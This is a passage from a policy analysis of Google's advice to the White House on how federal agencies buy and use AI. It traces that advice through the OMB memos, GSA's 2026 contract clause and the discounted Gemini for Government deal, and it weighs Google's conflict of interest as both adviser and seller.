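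It is also doubtful that a council would have added much, because the White House had updated its national plan for AI research in May 2023 and an official advisory committee on AI had just published its first annual report. The best argument for another body is probably that a commission like NSCAI could consider defense, research and talent together and take its findings to Congress.

No council of that name appears to have been created, and NSCAI does not appear to have been revived. The closest equivalent may be the AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), senior Pentagon officials will use the committee to set their department's AI policy, including on evaluation, which is a much narrower job than advising the whole government. Google's June 2026 paper does not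 mention a national council or NAIRR.

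## Government purchase and use of AI

Google also advised OSTP on how the government should buy and use AI. FedScoop reported in 2023 that Google wanted the government to reform procurement, train procurement staff in AI, remove barriers to using government data, and push agencies to use AI in their operations and decisions.

### Slow purchasing, untrained buyers and scattered data

A federal agency cannot sign up for an AI service as easily as a private company can. It has to define what it needs, invite offers, compare them and award a contract under general purchasing rules. Suppliers of cloud products must also have, or be seeking, approval from FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services. An agency official then has to authorize the system before anyone uses it, and by then the supplier may have released a better model.

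In its May 2023 white paper, Google recommended investing in the capabilities governments most need and buying from a wider range of companies. It named no particular rule to change, but its general complaint about purchasing rules has support from outside the industry. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that AI guidance added to the ordinary purchasing rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, especially when deciding at what stage to assess a system's risks.

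Faster purchasing helps only if buyers can tell a good system from a bad one. When an agency wants software that flags fraudulent benefit claims, the supplier's demonstration may look impressive because the supplier chose the examples. A trained buyer would test the software on the agency's own past claims, which the supplier has not seen, and count how many honest claimants it flagged. EPIC told OSTP that agencies routinely failed to evaluate the bias, privacy effects and operation of their AI tools, which suggests that Google was right about the need for training.

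The data proposal is harder to judge. Agencies keep records in separate systems, so a model may have access to only part of the government's data. In its white paper, Google blamed "institutional and bureaucratic barriers" for these silos and recommended better data governance. But some barriers protect people, such as a 2002 law that requires agencies to assess the effects on privacy before they build or buy technology that collects identifiable information. EPIC wanted the White House to add AI impact assessments to this requirement. Google's advice did not distinguish between such safeguards and red tape.

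As an example of how agencies could use AI, Google described small teams without computer science degrees adapting a system within hours or days to find a ship lost at sea. Decisions about individuals carry a different risk, because a claimant wrongly flagged for fraud could lose income without knowing why. EPIC cited a predictive policing tool in Pasco County, Florida, that was developed with federal funds. The sheriff's office used it to monitor and harass families, even when police acknowledged that their targets had broken no law and that the tool had only predicted they would.

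### Safeguards in the systems agencies buy

In question 26, OSTP asked how the government could work with the private sector to ensure that the AI it buys protects people's rights and safety. The press accounts do not include an answer from Google, though it may have given one that the reporters left out. They do report that Google supports NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which an agency could use to examine a supplier's system, but they do not connect the framework to purchasing.

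The white paper gives some idea of what Google might have accepted. It proposed documentation and expert assessments for high-risk systems, which would probably include the fraud software because it could threaten access to an essential service. But Google proposed these rules for AI in general and did not discuss what agencies should put in their contracts.

EPIC wanted AI vendors to provide regular audits and impact assessments, and vendors and agencies to meet conditions on transparency, data sources or responsible use before they received federal money. The same conditions could apply to state programs that use federal funds. EPIC noted that the Labor Department had made $1.6 billion available to help states modernize their computer systems and prevent identity fraud, and that much of it went to AI. The Justice Department had no record of which of its grants had paid for predictive policing.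 EPIC also wanted a public website describing every AI system that agencies were using or considering, including its purpose, inputs, logic and annual validation studies.

The Center for American Progress wanted the president to require federal agencies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House had published the Blueprint in 2022 with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, explanations of how systems are used, and alternatives for people who opt out. Shahi and Conner, writing for the center, proposed that agencies submit plans within 90 days and carry them out by 2024. To do business with the government, companies including Google would have had to assess their AI tools under NIST's framework, which was otherwise voluntary, and publish summaries.

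Google also wanted federal guidance before suppliers turned on generative AI by default in agencies' office software, including Google Workspace. It worried that sensitive information about citizens and government could end up in the data used to train AI models.

Required audits and assessments would take time, and large suppliers could handle them more easily than the newcomers Google said it wanted to attract. But an agency that skips them may not discover a system's faults until they have harmed someone.

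### The 2024 rules and Google's 2025 comments

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took up some of these concerns in March 2024. Its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to manage risks to the public's rights and safety. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the main duties for each agency were to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its AI uses, and follow minimum practices for uses that affected rights or safety. OMB issued a separate memo on buying AI later that year.

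EPIC and the Center for American Progress therefore got binding rules, but OMB wrote its own minimum practices instead of making the Blueprint compulsory. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) called the 2024 guidance the first binding government-wide safeguards.

Google set out its own position in March 2025, in comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. These comments, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), were much more specific about purchasing than the white paper. Google wanted agencies to reuse one another's security approvals, accept industry certifications and monitor systems automatically. It also wanted compulsory open data standards, so that agencies could move their information between suppliers, and action against anticompetitive licensing and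 bundling (selling products together as a package).

Google argued that agencies should not impose special requirements on a product just because it contains AI, and that any extra rules should address the risks of the particular use. This makes sense for a spelling checker, which needs less scrutiny than fraud-detection software, but some risks come with AI in almost any use. For example, a supplier can update a model after the sale and change its behavior, or train it on the agency's confidential data.

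Google recommended keeping the existing risk guidelines for national security, including limits on use, minimum practices for high-impact systems, and monitoring. This is the closest Google's published comments come to answering question 26, but Google did not ask for the same protections at civilian agencies, such as those that pay benefits. Google also wanted the government to release more datasets, partly because they could help companies train commercial models. Releasing them would benefit AI developers even if it didn't improve public services.

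### The 2025 replacements

OMB replaced both memos in April 2025. In a release about the new policies, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Google had made a similar complaint, but Brookings found more continuity than change in the rules.

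The new memo on use combined the two earlier risk categories into "high-impact AI," which covers systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The fraud software would almost certainly qualify. The agency would have to test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and allow for human intervention. According to the National Law Review, agencies also have to offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements. They can grant waivers but must disclose them. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, 16 months later than the Biden deadline.

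OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable. If agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they define themselves and should keep it from the vendor. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent. They must also protect agencies from lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. To help procurement staff, OMB told the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, to plan public buying guides and build an internal library of contract language and negotiated prices.

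Some of this matches what Google wanted, especially help for buyers and the ability to move data. However, Google's influence is doubtful because, in its own comments, the company credited the 2024 purchasing memo with promoting systems that work across several vendors.

OMB exempted common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. That left part of Shahi and Conner's concern about office software unresolved. A word processor used mainly for its AI features would probably fall under the rules, but the boundary is vague.

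### GSA's contract clause

Brookings pointed out that OMB's memos bind agencies but not their suppliers, so the safeguards depend on what agencies write into contracts. GSA issued a standard clause in the fall of 2026, which *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes in detail. The clause took full effect on October 19 and expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's output more biased or weakens its safety guardrails. The government can run its own tests and suspend a language model at any time.

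This answers question 26 fairly directly, more than three years after OSTP asked it. It also places AI-specific duties on suppliers, which Google had wanted agencies to avoid unless the planned use created particular risks.

The most disputed part concerns political content. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles." EPIC and three other groups objected to how GSA's draft applied those principles. GSA removed most of the language, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content." *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quoted Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worried that officials could use this vague phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political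 abuse than the draft.

### Gemini for 47 cents

Google had meanwhile become a much larger presence in this market. MeriTalk reported that in April 2025 Google agreed to sell Google Workspace to federal agencies at a temporary 71 percent discount. That August, GSA (2025) announced an agreement for "Gemini for Government" at $0.47 per agency. The package included Gemini models, cloud services, enterprise search, image and video generation, and tools for employees to build their own AI agents.

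GSA originally described the offer as valid through 2026. According to *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), Carahsoft, a reseller, advertised the price as a promotional rate for an agency's first 12 months, with free training and help setting up secure Google Cloud environments. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the offer expired on November 15, 2026, and that Google extended it. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on November 25 (SI stands for "super intelligence," GSA's new name for AI), shows $0.47 per agency until February 2027 but gives no price after that.

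Other suppliers have made similar offers. GSA lists xAI at $0.42 per agency and Perplexity at $0.25. OpenAI switched from a flat fee to usage-based pricing in September, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). OpenAI now gives agencies 50 percent off tokens, the small units of text that AI companies bill for, while Anthropic gives 40 percent off. If Google follows, an agency's bill will depend on how much its employees use Gemini. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly.

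### Google as adviser and seller

The Gemini agreement came two years after the OSTP comments, and there is no evidence that the comments led to it. Still, Google had a clear conflict of interest in 2023, because every agency that adopted AI was a potential customer and faster purchasing would bring in revenue sooner. Google's relationship with the government has since become closer. In October 2026, GSA's administrator appeared with Google executives at the company's Public Sector Summit, where Google launched another Gemini product for government (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*).

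Suppliers know the obstacles to government purchasing first-hand. An official usually sees one agency's approval process, while a supplier may go through much the same process at dozens and can show where agencies duplicate work. Wider competition can also help buyers. In 2025 Google complained of "legacy vendors" whose products were insecure and expensive. Google didn't name these vendors and would gain if agencies left them, but agencies would also gain if they could switch suppliers easily. At least for now, competition has given agencies several AI products for less than a dollar each.

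Whether the benefit lasts depends on how easily agencies can leave Google. An agency whose employees have built agents in Gemini and whose data is stored in Google's cloud may find it hard to switch when the promotion ends. OMB suggested that agencies favor vendors with uniform public prices and without bulk deals, product tying or exclusive discounts. Google's offer meets the pricing criterion, since every agency sees the same price, but fits less well with the others because it combines AI tools and cloud services in one heavily discounted package. That doesn't make it anticompetitive, but Google's argument for portability should apply to Gemini too.

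Google's most credible proposal is to train procurement staff, because informed buyers are harder to mislead, although free supplier training is a poor substitute for independent training. Google's general push for agencies to use AI deserves more caution, since the company would profit even from systems that an agency did not need. GSA now advises agencies to start with a specific problem and try a product with a small group of users before buying it widely. OMB also wants agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using it.
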